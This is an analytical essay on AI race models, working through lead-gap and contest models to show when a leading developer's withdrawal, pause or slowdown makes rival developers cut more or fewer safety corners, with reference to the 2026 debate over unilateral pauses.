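# How a leader's restraint changes rivals' safety corner-cutting in AI race models

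## The question, and what a race model contains

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of a competition in which several developers (firms or states) try to be the first to build a powerful AI system and can go faster by taking less care. An early example is the lead-gap model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Researchers use such models mostly to study how much competition reduces safety and what might restore some of it.

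The leader is the developer with the highest capability at a given moment. A follower is any developer behind it that still pursues general AI, meaning systems able to do most intellectual work. Suppose the leader decides to stop at narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. The followers might then take more care because nobody is pulling away from them anymore, or less care because they now have a chance to win a race that had looked lost. The worry is corner-cutting, which means going faster by choosing less safety than one would with no rival.

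### Two views of a leader who stops

On one view, a leader who stops lets people who care less about safety win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about states in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series on the road to superintelligence. He expects a neck-and-neck race between the United States and China to push both to abandon caution. In his account, only a comfortable lead leaves room for care, because the leader can then "cash in" part of it, for instance by delaying six months at a critical point or by moving computing power from capability to safety research. A two-month lead would leave no margin for this. He adds that a rival willing to be less careful could finish the last stage faster and overtake the leader.

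Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a similar argument into its safety policy. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to the research institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with a conditional one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It also has a commercial interest in continuing, although that does not settle whether the argument is right. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November 2026 that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", in an essay quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace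 the Frontier, Part 2"*.

In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post that the company Mechanize sponsored, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that precautions are costly and that firms need a lead and some market power to take them. He argues that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. This is a claim about how companies would change their behaviour, whereas Anthropic's point is about who sets the pace. A careless follower that moves into first place may put the world in more danger without changing its behaviour. Whether it also cuts more corners than it did while chasing is a separate question, and a harder one to settle.

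The opposite view is that developers cut corners because they are chasing a rival or being chased by one, so a leader who eases off reduces the pressure on the others. In the process Armstrong and colleagues describe, each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, until no team gains by cutting further. Advocates of restraint hope this also works in reverse, with each team restoring precautions as the others do.

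Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defends restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that AI development is not clearly an arms race. If a powerful system would almost certainly kill its own builder, the existence of other builders is no reason to hurry, and at middling odds of that outcome a developer does best to copy what the other does. Grace does not promise that stopping alone would work. If a rival is racing because it misjudges its own interest, she recommends restraint only when combined with talking to that rival. She returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where she compares the race to cities rushing to haul wooden horses through their gates for fear that their enemies will do so first. Whether rushing benefits any of the cities depends on what is inside the horses.

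Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to recommending a stop at narrow systems. On the institute's podcast, he argues for purpose-built tools under human control instead of racing to replace people. He also wants international cooperation, so his proposal does not depend on one leader stopping alone.

In the autumn of 2026 the dispute centred on the slogan SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it asks employees who think their company is reckless to leave and to warn governments and the press. Others, including Decker, also apply the term to companies that stop. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed SURA because he wanted to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can and use their lead to make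 it safe. Buterin replied that this amounts in practice to the nationalists' plan of winning the race because "we are the good guys".

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company halts its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to signal seriousness to China. If negotiations then failed, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

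The camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides against Alexander but still finds the practical differences smaller than they first appear. Aschenbrenner and the advocates of restraint agree that a close race erodes caution. They disagree about how a stop would affect the race. Aschenbrenner and Decker think it uses up the lead that allowed for caution, while the other side thinks it removes a reason to race. The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI start from the same competitive pressure, which the 1,386 company employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describe as falling on every company and country.

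### The parts of a race model

Every race model has at least two developers and gives each a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI. The lead gap is the difference in capability between one developer and the next one behind it. Each developer then chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. In the 2013 model, a developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins.

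Grace's spreadsheet models, which accompany the 2022 essay, are looser. Two players, Alice and Bob, each divide a fixed amount of effort between safety and capability. Alice's chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve as she puts more into capability relative to Bob, so the stronger player can still lose. Each player's total safety is their own safety work plus a fraction of the other's, since safety research can help a rival too. In a second version, the players choose only their speed, and Grace sets the amount of safety work. A follower who speeds up in the first version must do less safety work, but in the second they can speed up without deciding to do less.

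The prize is the extra value that only the winner gets, such as profit or military power. Developers also risk a disaster, which can be private or shared. A private disaster hurts only the developer that causes it, as when a faulty product ruins a firm. A shared disaster hurts everyone, including careful developers and those that had already left the race, so a leader who stops avoids the harm from its own mistakes but not from a follower's. The modeller also has to decide how bad it is to lose to a rival who succeeds safely, which may matter little to a firm but matters a lot to a government that expects conquest to follow.

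In one setting of Grace's spreadsheet, Bob invests everything in capability. Alice has an even chance of being first if she does the same, and no chance if she puts everything into safety. AI that does not share its makers' goals has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and half of Alice's safety work carries over to Bob. Alice still does best to put everything into safety, because she values a win by Bob with half her safety work more than an even chance of winning with none. Grace holds Bob's choice fixed, so the example helps show whether Alice should hold back, but not how Bob would react if she did.

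### Best responses, complements and substitutes

A developer's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. A game from Grace's essay illustrates both. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build powerful AI or to pass. A developer that builds loses one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each loses ten units. If there is no disaster, a lone builder takes ten units from the other developer, while two builders take nothing from each other. The table gives the average payoffs, with A's first.

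| | B passes | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B builds, A loses six by building and ten by passing, so A should build. If B passes, A loses one by building and nothing by passing, so A should pass. The same is true for B, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both build and one in which both pass. Both developers are better off when both pass.

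Economists call such choices strategic complements when one developer's slowing down makes it best for the others to slow down too. Under strategic substitutes, the others speed up. The same table becomes a case of substitutes if a rival's safe victory takes nothing from the loser and a lone winner gains fourteen units instead of ten. Passing while the rival builds then has a payoff of −5, and building alone has a payoff of 1. A should therefore pass if B builds (−5 beats −6) and build if B passes (1 beats 0). In that game, a leader that passes gives its follower a reason to build.

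Restraint may also change nothing. Under Grace's original payoffs, a developer does better to build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and to pass if it is above 90%, whatever the other developer does. One developer's choice changes what the other should do only when the chance is between those figures. Followers act on their own estimates of the chance, so a follower who puts it at 5% will build regardless, however wrong the estimate is. This is one reason Lifland cares about what a pause would signal.

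The table doesn't include the option of building slowly or carefully. A follower that responds to a leader's restraint by speeding up may be hiring people and buying chips while its safety work continues unchanged. To distinguish this from corner-cutting, a model needs to include safety as a choice separate from speed.

### Withdrawal, pause and slowdown

Restraint is any choice by the leader to go slower or stop earlier than it could. In a withdrawal, the leader gives up general AI for good and keeps only narrow systems. In a pause, the leader stops but can resume. In a slowdown, the leader stays in the race but spends more on safety or less on capability.

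A model can predict different effects for these forms of restraint because they change different parts of it. Withdrawal removes a player, so the nearest follower becomes the leader, and the gap that matters is now between it and the next developer. If only one developer remains, it may still be careless, but it has no rival to cut corners for. A slowdown leaves the number of players unchanged, and the original leader can still win. The slowdown may also be slight. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the US–China race by perhaps 1–2%.

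A model can represent a pause only if it includes time, because when everyone chooses once and simultaneously, the leader has no later chance to resume. In a model with time, much depends on what would end the pause and on the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay for as long as it takes to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A follower who narrows that lead enough therefore brings Anthropic back into the race. Irving's pause ends if the others fail to join it, which gives them a reason to hold back that a permanent withdrawal would not.

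Hardly anyone in the dispute proposes that a leader withdraw alone and permanently. Alexander notes that most people who discuss a halt want a mutual one, and Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last an extremely long time. Evidence about a pause, a slowdown or a race with one fewer competitor therefore applies to withdrawal only with further assumptions.

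### How restraint can reach the followers

A leader's restraint can change how much its rivals cut corners on safety in four ways. Followers may have less need to catch up, because the leader is no longer pulling away. They may now have a chance at a prize the leader seemed sure to win, which makes speed worth more to them. They may start competing with each other for the place the leader has left. And they may have less know-how to learn from or steal, because a leader that stops also stops making discoveries.

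Several of these routes can operate at once and in opposite directions, so the net effect depends on their sizes. Models can show how each route works and when one outweighs another, but their conclusions hold only as far as their assumptions do. In experiments, people or AI systems play simplified races, and researchers can change one feature at a time, but the players don't risk losing a company or a war. Past races had real stakes, but when a rival changed its safety practices after a competitor slowed down, the cause may have been new laws, new funding or an accident rather than the slowdown.

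## The lead-gap model, and what happens when the leader leaves

No team leaves the race in the lead-gap model that Armstrong and colleagues published in *AI & Society* in 2016. But the model gives a level of safety for any set of capabilities, so we can remove the leader and work out what the other teams do. This approach can represent a leader's withdrawal and, if we change the order of moves, a slowdown. It can't represent a pause because the model doesn't include time.

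### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first general AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

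The maximum μ measures how much talent matters compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 5, most pairs of teams differ in talent by more than 1 point, so recklessness seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, a team without precautions beats almost any careful rival.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Beating an equally safe rival is therefore worth e × s, where s is the probability that the winner avoids a disaster. This gain tempts teams to cut corners.

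### How much safety the teams choose

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which raises its expected payoff by es × ε/μ. The cut also makes failure more likely when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

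When each team knows its own capability x but not the others', every team in equilibrium sets its safety level to a fixed fraction a of its capability, so its score is (1 − a)x. Cutting safety by ε lets a team overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − a) higher. Balancing the gain from those extra wins against the added risk gives a = 1/(en − e + 1). Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway, while a weak team has little to lose by cutting safety because it wins only if all the others are weaker.

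If all capabilities are public, the lead gap decides everything. Call it Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower starts Δ behind, so it can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning gives it about s − Δ, and losing gives it (1 − e)s. It prefers to win if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/e and still win, but no more careful than that:

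winner's safety = Δ/e, with a ceiling of 1.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

The follower's safety matters for corner-cutting, even though the follower loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) analyses a two-player version in which luck also affects who wins. It has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomises. As luck disappears, the leader's safety approaches the level given by the rule above, and the follower's approaches 1 − e times the leader's. At an enmity of 1, the follower drops every precaution and still loses, but its willingness to do so stops the leader from being more careful.

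In the public case, the capabilities of n teams divide the range from 0 to μ into n + 1 intervals, each with an average length of μ/(n + 1). The lead gap is one of these intervals, so average safety is μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is no larger than e. When μ and e are both 1, average risk is 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues find that higher enmity never makes the race safer, and that risk falls as talent becomes more important relative to risk-taking. Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public, and also when they are unknown to everyone, unless every team is already choosing full safety.

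The exception is private information. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the model's formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

A newer model gives a result in the same direction as the main one. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. However, they compare concentrated and fragmented industries with the same total resources, whereas a leader who withdraws may take its resources out of the race altogether.

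Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. Whether private or public knowledge is less safe depends on enmity and on μ, as these values from the paper's formulas for two teams show.

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
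| **μ = 0.5, e = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When capabilities are private, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. When they are public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are. As μ grows, the chance that all teams are weak shrinks faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public knowledge eventually becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

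### When the leader withdraws

Armstrong and colleagues compare races of different sizes, but they do not examine what happens when the best team leaves a race. So although one fewer team usually means less risk, their paper does not show that a race becomes safer when its leader leaves. The results below on withdrawal and slowdown are not in the paper, but follow from applying its rules to the remaining teams.

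If the leader leaves a two-team race, the remaining team has no rival. Its expected payoff is then s, so it chooses full safety, and risk falls to zero whatever the gap or the enmity was. This result depends on the lone developer knowing how to make its system safe, caring about disaster as much as the model assumes, and expecting no newcomer.

With three or more teams, the second team's safety now depends on its gap over the third. The table shows two races with an enmity of 1.

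| Capabilities | Lead gap before | Risk before | Lead gap after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.35 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 95% |

In the first race, two strong teams force each other to cut corners. When one leaves, the other has a comfortable lead and can use half of the scale for safety. In the second race, the leader has a comfortable lead, and when it leaves, two weaker teams remain almost level.

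On average these effects cancel exactly. With three teams and μ and e both at 1, average risk is 75%. Removing a random team lowers it to 67%, the average for a two-team race, but removing the leader leaves it at 75%. This is because the gaps between neighboring uniform draws all have the same probability distribution, so the gap between the second and third teams is distributed like the gap between the first and second. The effects cancel for any μ and e, in any race that starts with at least three teams.

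It also shows that when a random team leaves, the whole reduction in average risk comes from the cases in which the runner-up leaves. If the runner-up leaves, the two gaps merge into one with an average of 0.5, and average risk falls to 50%. If the third team leaves, the lead gap stays the same and average risk remains 75%.

How the leader's withdrawal affects risk depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead, risk falls from 90% to an average of 70% when it leaves. If it is 0.5 ahead, risk rises from 50% to an average of 83%, because less of the scale is left for the gaps below. The break-even lead in a three-team race is 0.25. In this model, the leader's departure does the most damage when its lead is long, which is also when stopping might seem safest. That supports Aschenbrenner's case for a comfortable lead, provided the leader uses it to take more care.

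In the second race in the table, where enmity is 1, the follower cuts slightly fewer corners after the leader leaves than it did while chasing. Its safety rises from 0 (no precautions) to 0.05. Risk still nearly doubles because a reckless team that used to lose now wins.

At lower enmity, the follower can also cut more corners after the leader withdraws. With the same capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 1 and the follower's is 0.5. After the withdrawal, the follower's safety drops to 0.1 and risk rises from 0% to 90%. In the first race, the follower's safety instead rises from 0.1 to 1. As long as both gaps are smaller than the enmity e, the follower cuts more corners after a withdrawal if its lead over the third team is less than 1 − e times its previous gap to the leader. Roughly, the third team has to be much closer to the follower than the follower was to the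 leader.

Under private information, the leader's departure can raise average risk even though the remaining teams take more care. With three teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. After the leader leaves, the other two raise their safety to two thirds of their capability because they face fewer rivals. Average risk still rises from 62.5% to 66.7%, because the winner's average capability falls from 0.75 to 0.5, which outweighs the extra care. If a random team had left instead, average risk would have fallen to 55.6%. At an enmity of 1, the two effects of the leader's departure cancel and average risk stays at 75%.

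If nobody knows any capabilities, no team knows that it is the leader, and the question does not arise.

### When the leader slows down

To represent a slowdown, the model has the leader commit to a safety level s before a single follower responds. If s exceeds Δ/e, the follower undercuts the leader and wins with a safety level just below s − Δ, because it gives up only as much safety as it must to win. With a lead of Δ = 0.3 and an enmity of e = 1, the outcomes are as follows.

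| Leader's safety | Who wins | Winner's safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | Follower | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1 | Follower | 0.7 | 30% |

A little extra restraint by the leader is worse than none because it lets the follower win, and the follower can make up its gap of 0.3 only by cutting safety. Once the follower is winning, it needs to stay only just ahead, so whenever the leader adds more safety, the follower can add the same amount. In this example, the leader has to reach a safety level of 0.6 before the winner is as safe as it was at the start, and anything beyond that is an improvement.

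Slowing down past the threshold never helps a leader with a long lead. At an enmity of 1, this is true of any lead above 0.5. For example, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can win with a safety of 0.6, but if it raises its safety to 1, the follower wins with a safety of 0.4.

A leader with an enmity of 1 would not choose to lose in this way, because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it would. Winning at the threshold gives it 0.2, while committing to full safety lets the follower win with a safety of 0.9, which is worth 0.45 to the leader and cuts the risk from 80% to 10%. But this works only if the commitment is binding. Otherwise, once the follower has settled on 0.9, the leader could win by lowering its own safety slightly, and a follower that expects this will not choose 0.9.

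Slowdown also differs from withdrawal because the follower still has to beat the leader. In the two-team race with a lead of 0.3, risk falls to zero if the leader withdraws, but only to 30% if it stays in with full safety. A third team can remove the benefit of either slowdown or withdrawal. With capabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.35 and an enmity of 1, a leader that moves to full safety loses to the second team, which must also stay ahead of the third, so the winner's safety is again 0.05.

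### How much depends on the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that teams might have fuzzy information or different levels of enmity, and that a step-by-step process might replace the jump to equilibrium. They judged the simple version good enough to give useful insights, but some of these simplifications determine what the model predicts when the leader withdraws.

The effects cancel exactly on average because capabilities are drawn from a uniform distribution. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, with many weak teams and a few far ahead, the gap between the top two teams is on average twice the gap between the second and third. With three teams, an average capability of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, withdrawal then raises average risk from about 80% to 90%. The result reverses if teams cluster near the frontier. When the density of teams rises in proportion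 to capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, withdrawal lowers average risk from 83% to 77%. The effect of withdrawal therefore depends in practice on whether the leader is well ahead of a closely packed field or is one of two teams at the front.

Whether a withdrawal raises or lowers risk can depend on the assumption of equal enmity. When enmities differ, each rival limits the leader's safety to the capability gap between them divided by the rival's enmity towards the leader, and the leader's safety is the lowest of these limits. With capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and every enmity at 1, the leader's withdrawal lowers risk from 80% to 70%. If the enmity between the first two teams is only 0.2 and the third remains hostile to both, the second team no longer constrains the leader and the third limits its safety to 0.5. The leader's withdrawal then raises risk from 50% to 70%. A leader whose closest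 follower is an ally therefore gives up more safety by leaving than its narrow lead suggests.

Teams could also lower enmity by agreement. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which developers promise to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. The number d measures dislike of such donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), because the winner and the losers now share part of the prize.

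If the firms sign before anyone knows who leads, they can guarantee full safety only by pledging everything. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, this pledge is in their interest if d is at most about 0.4. Once capabilities are known, a smaller pledge is enough, and the leader gains from it for any d up to 1/(1 + s), where s is the safety it would otherwise choose.

Such a clause could undo the harm from a bad withdrawal. When the withdrawal left two teams 0.05 apart, with d at 0.2, a pledge of 96% would bring the new leader to full safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.05 to about 0.81. When the withdrawal left a gap of 0.5, a pledge of 56% would be enough. But the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

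The model also holds capabilities fixed and lets each team choose only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify fixed capabilities by arguing that such races are too short for states to expand their budgets much. That argument is weaker if the leader withdraws, because the remaining teams start further from the goal and may need years to reach it. During that time they could hire the leader's former staff, and the gap between the remaining teams could widen or close.

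*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which knowledge grows over time and each side decides when to deploy. A wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles while it is behind, and risk falls when it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back until it catches up. Moving a hostile and capable follower into first place could therefore lead it to take fewer risks, although the paper models a follower catching up rather than a leader leaving.

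Another assumption is that a disaster is always at least as bad as losing, but never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), the harm from a disaster can far exceed the value of a safe victory. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses", which means taking full precautions. A pausing state can still win, so this is a slowdown in the terms used here.

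Their formulas show that in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty and a lead of 0.2, the leader prefers to hold back, whatever its rival does, once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The follower races against a restrained leader until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38% when the leader holds back. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

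If the leader races, however, the same follower also races until the cost reaches about 16. Between 3.6 and 16, it stops only if the leader does. The leader's restraint in this model either stops the follower or leaves it racing as before. It can't make the follower more reckless, because the model gives racing only one level of danger.

### Luck, and what an announcement reveals

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin, so a team can lose the race by being slightly more restrained, and two evenly matched teams with an enmity of 1 abandon all precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with odds that depend on m, the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and a 73% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model.

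Luck makes corner-cutting less rewarding. Their equations imply that two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety of 2/m, or 0.4 when m is 5. A withdrawal that leaves two equally capable followers is therefore less dangerous when nobody is sure how to build general AI. Luck also removes the sudden jump in the slowdown table. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) even finds that rivals slow down when one lab does, in a calibrated model where winning depends on chance.

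Decisiveness also changes the findings on information. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that learning their own capability never makes teams safer. But public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races, and in their main example the switch comes at an m of about 6. Public knowledge leads teams to relax when they discover they are far apart and to race harder when they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part.

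This matters for withdrawal because a leader that stops publicly gives its rivals information. In the 2013 model with private information, the leader's departure alone makes the others more careful, as shown above. Learning exactly how capable the leader was doesn't make them any more or less careful, because the formula for their safety does not include the top of the capability scale.

The effect is different if the announcement leads the remaining teams to learn where they stand relative to each other. In the example with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, average risk after the withdrawal would fall from 67% to 53% if their capabilities became public. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 3, it would rise from 30% to 40%. So a leader that prompts such disclosure could raise or lower the risk, and it would need to know how hostile its followers are to each other to predict which.

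Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with military races:

| | Follower close to a capable leader | Follower far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Capabilities public** | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

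In the missile case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

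Sputnik was a credible demonstration of Soviet capability, and it spurred on a close rival rather than discouraging it. The United States launched its own satellite within four months. Cases like this are better evidence about how fast rivals move than about whether they cut corners on safety, since a state can build more missiles without making each one more dangerous.

An announcement can also change how decisive the race appears. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their findings on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. A leader that declares it has stopped just short of general AI may likewise convince its followers that the goal is close and the route is known. The declaration may also convince them that the danger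 is real, which would have the opposite effect. Neither version of the model predicts which message followers would take more seriously, and experiments are needed to test whether people who fall behind calculate like these teams at all.

Finally, the followers have to believe that the leader has stopped. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Credible news of Germany's failure would not necessarily have stopped the project, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

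## Contest models: when rivals slow down and when they speed up

In a contest model, as in the version of the lead-gap model with luck, going faster improves a developer's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. A leader that holds back therefore gives up only part of its chance of winning, and every rival's chance rises a little. Whether the rivals then slow down or speed up depends on how much a developer gains from extra speed once its chances have improved.

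*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, derives one condition under which rivals respond to a lab's slowdown by slowing down and another under which they speed up. All the labs in the paper start level, so the results don't directly cover a leader with a head start.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan models a takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. It chooses the share for capability research once and keeps to it. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get whatever is left. A larger research share brings forward the date T at which the lab completes the takeoff. Each lab's payoff is

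e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out every lab's payoff. H is the industry's hazard added up over the whole period, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The second factor discounts the payoff for later arrival at a rate r of 0.25% a month. The bracket contains what the lab expects to own at the end: a stake B, which it keeps even if it loses, and a prize Π, which it wins with probability p.

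Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor, set by a parameter κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time.

Delay gives safety research more time, but it also means a lab spends more months running dangerous systems. In the calibrated model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been, and in the main calibration this benefit outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research did not reduce the hazard, delay would only prolong the exposure, and no lab would slow down even under a common rule.

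A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction the hurdle. Take three labs and a prize worth three times each lab's stake. A month's delay costs a lab 0.25% of its payoff in discounting and 2.5% in lost chances at the prize. Since each lab contributes only a third of the industry's hazard, the month has to reduce the hazard from its own development by three times that sum, or 8.3%. For N labs, the formula is

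hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). A rule that binds every lab faces a hurdle of only r, or 0.25%, because somebody wins the prize whatever the common pace and the rule takes the whole hazard into account.

Three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they put 0.06% into capability research, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk. If a lottery decided who got the prize, labs acting separately would put in 0.33% and run a 12% risk. They would also slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead.

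### The condition for slowing down

Suppose each lab's stake is 1 and the prize is 3. In a level race between three labs, each expects to end up with 2, which is its stake plus a one-third chance of the prize. A month's head start adds 1.7 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of what it expects to have. If one lab leaves, the other two have even chances and each expects to end up with 2.5. A month's head start now adds 1.9 points and is worth 0.056, but that is only 2.25% of what the lab expects to have. The percentage matters because a catastrophe would destroy everything the lab expects to have.

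A better chance of winning therefore pulls a rival in both directions. Odds respond most to a head start when the race is close to even, which makes speed more effective. But a lab with better prospects also has more to lose. Gan shows that near a level race, rivals answer a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

and by speeding up if the ratio is smaller. In the terms used earlier, a large prize makes the labs' choices strategic complements and a small one makes them substitutes. The table applies the condition to different numbers of labs. Its last column is an inference from Gan's formulas for the case in which one lab leaves altogether and each remaining lab is as dangerous as before.

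| Labs in the race | Rivals slow after a small slowdown if the prize exceeds | Rivals slow after a withdrawal if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (always) | 0 (always) |
| 3 | 3 stakes | 1 stake |
| 4 | 8 stakes | 5 stakes |

With two labs, each has an even chance of winning, and a slightly better chance doesn't make speed any more effective. It only gives the rival more to lose, so the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. With four labs, each has a 25% chance, and a better chance makes a head start noticeably more useful. The rival then slows down only if the prize is very large, because only then does it have enough to lose to outweigh the added benefit of speed.

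A larger prize makes rivals more willing to follow a restrained lab, even though it also makes every lab race harder to begin with. When a lab's chances of winning improve, a larger prize makes that gain more valuable, and the lab would lose it in a catastrophe.

Gan states the condition for equal labs, but the formula behind it also covers unequal ones. It implies that when a rival slows down slightly, a lab slows down too if its own chance of winning is above 1/(1 + √(1 + Π/B)), and speeds up if its chance is below that. If the prize is three times the stake, this threshold is one third, so a close follower with a 40% chance would slow down, while a distant one with a 15% chance would speed up.

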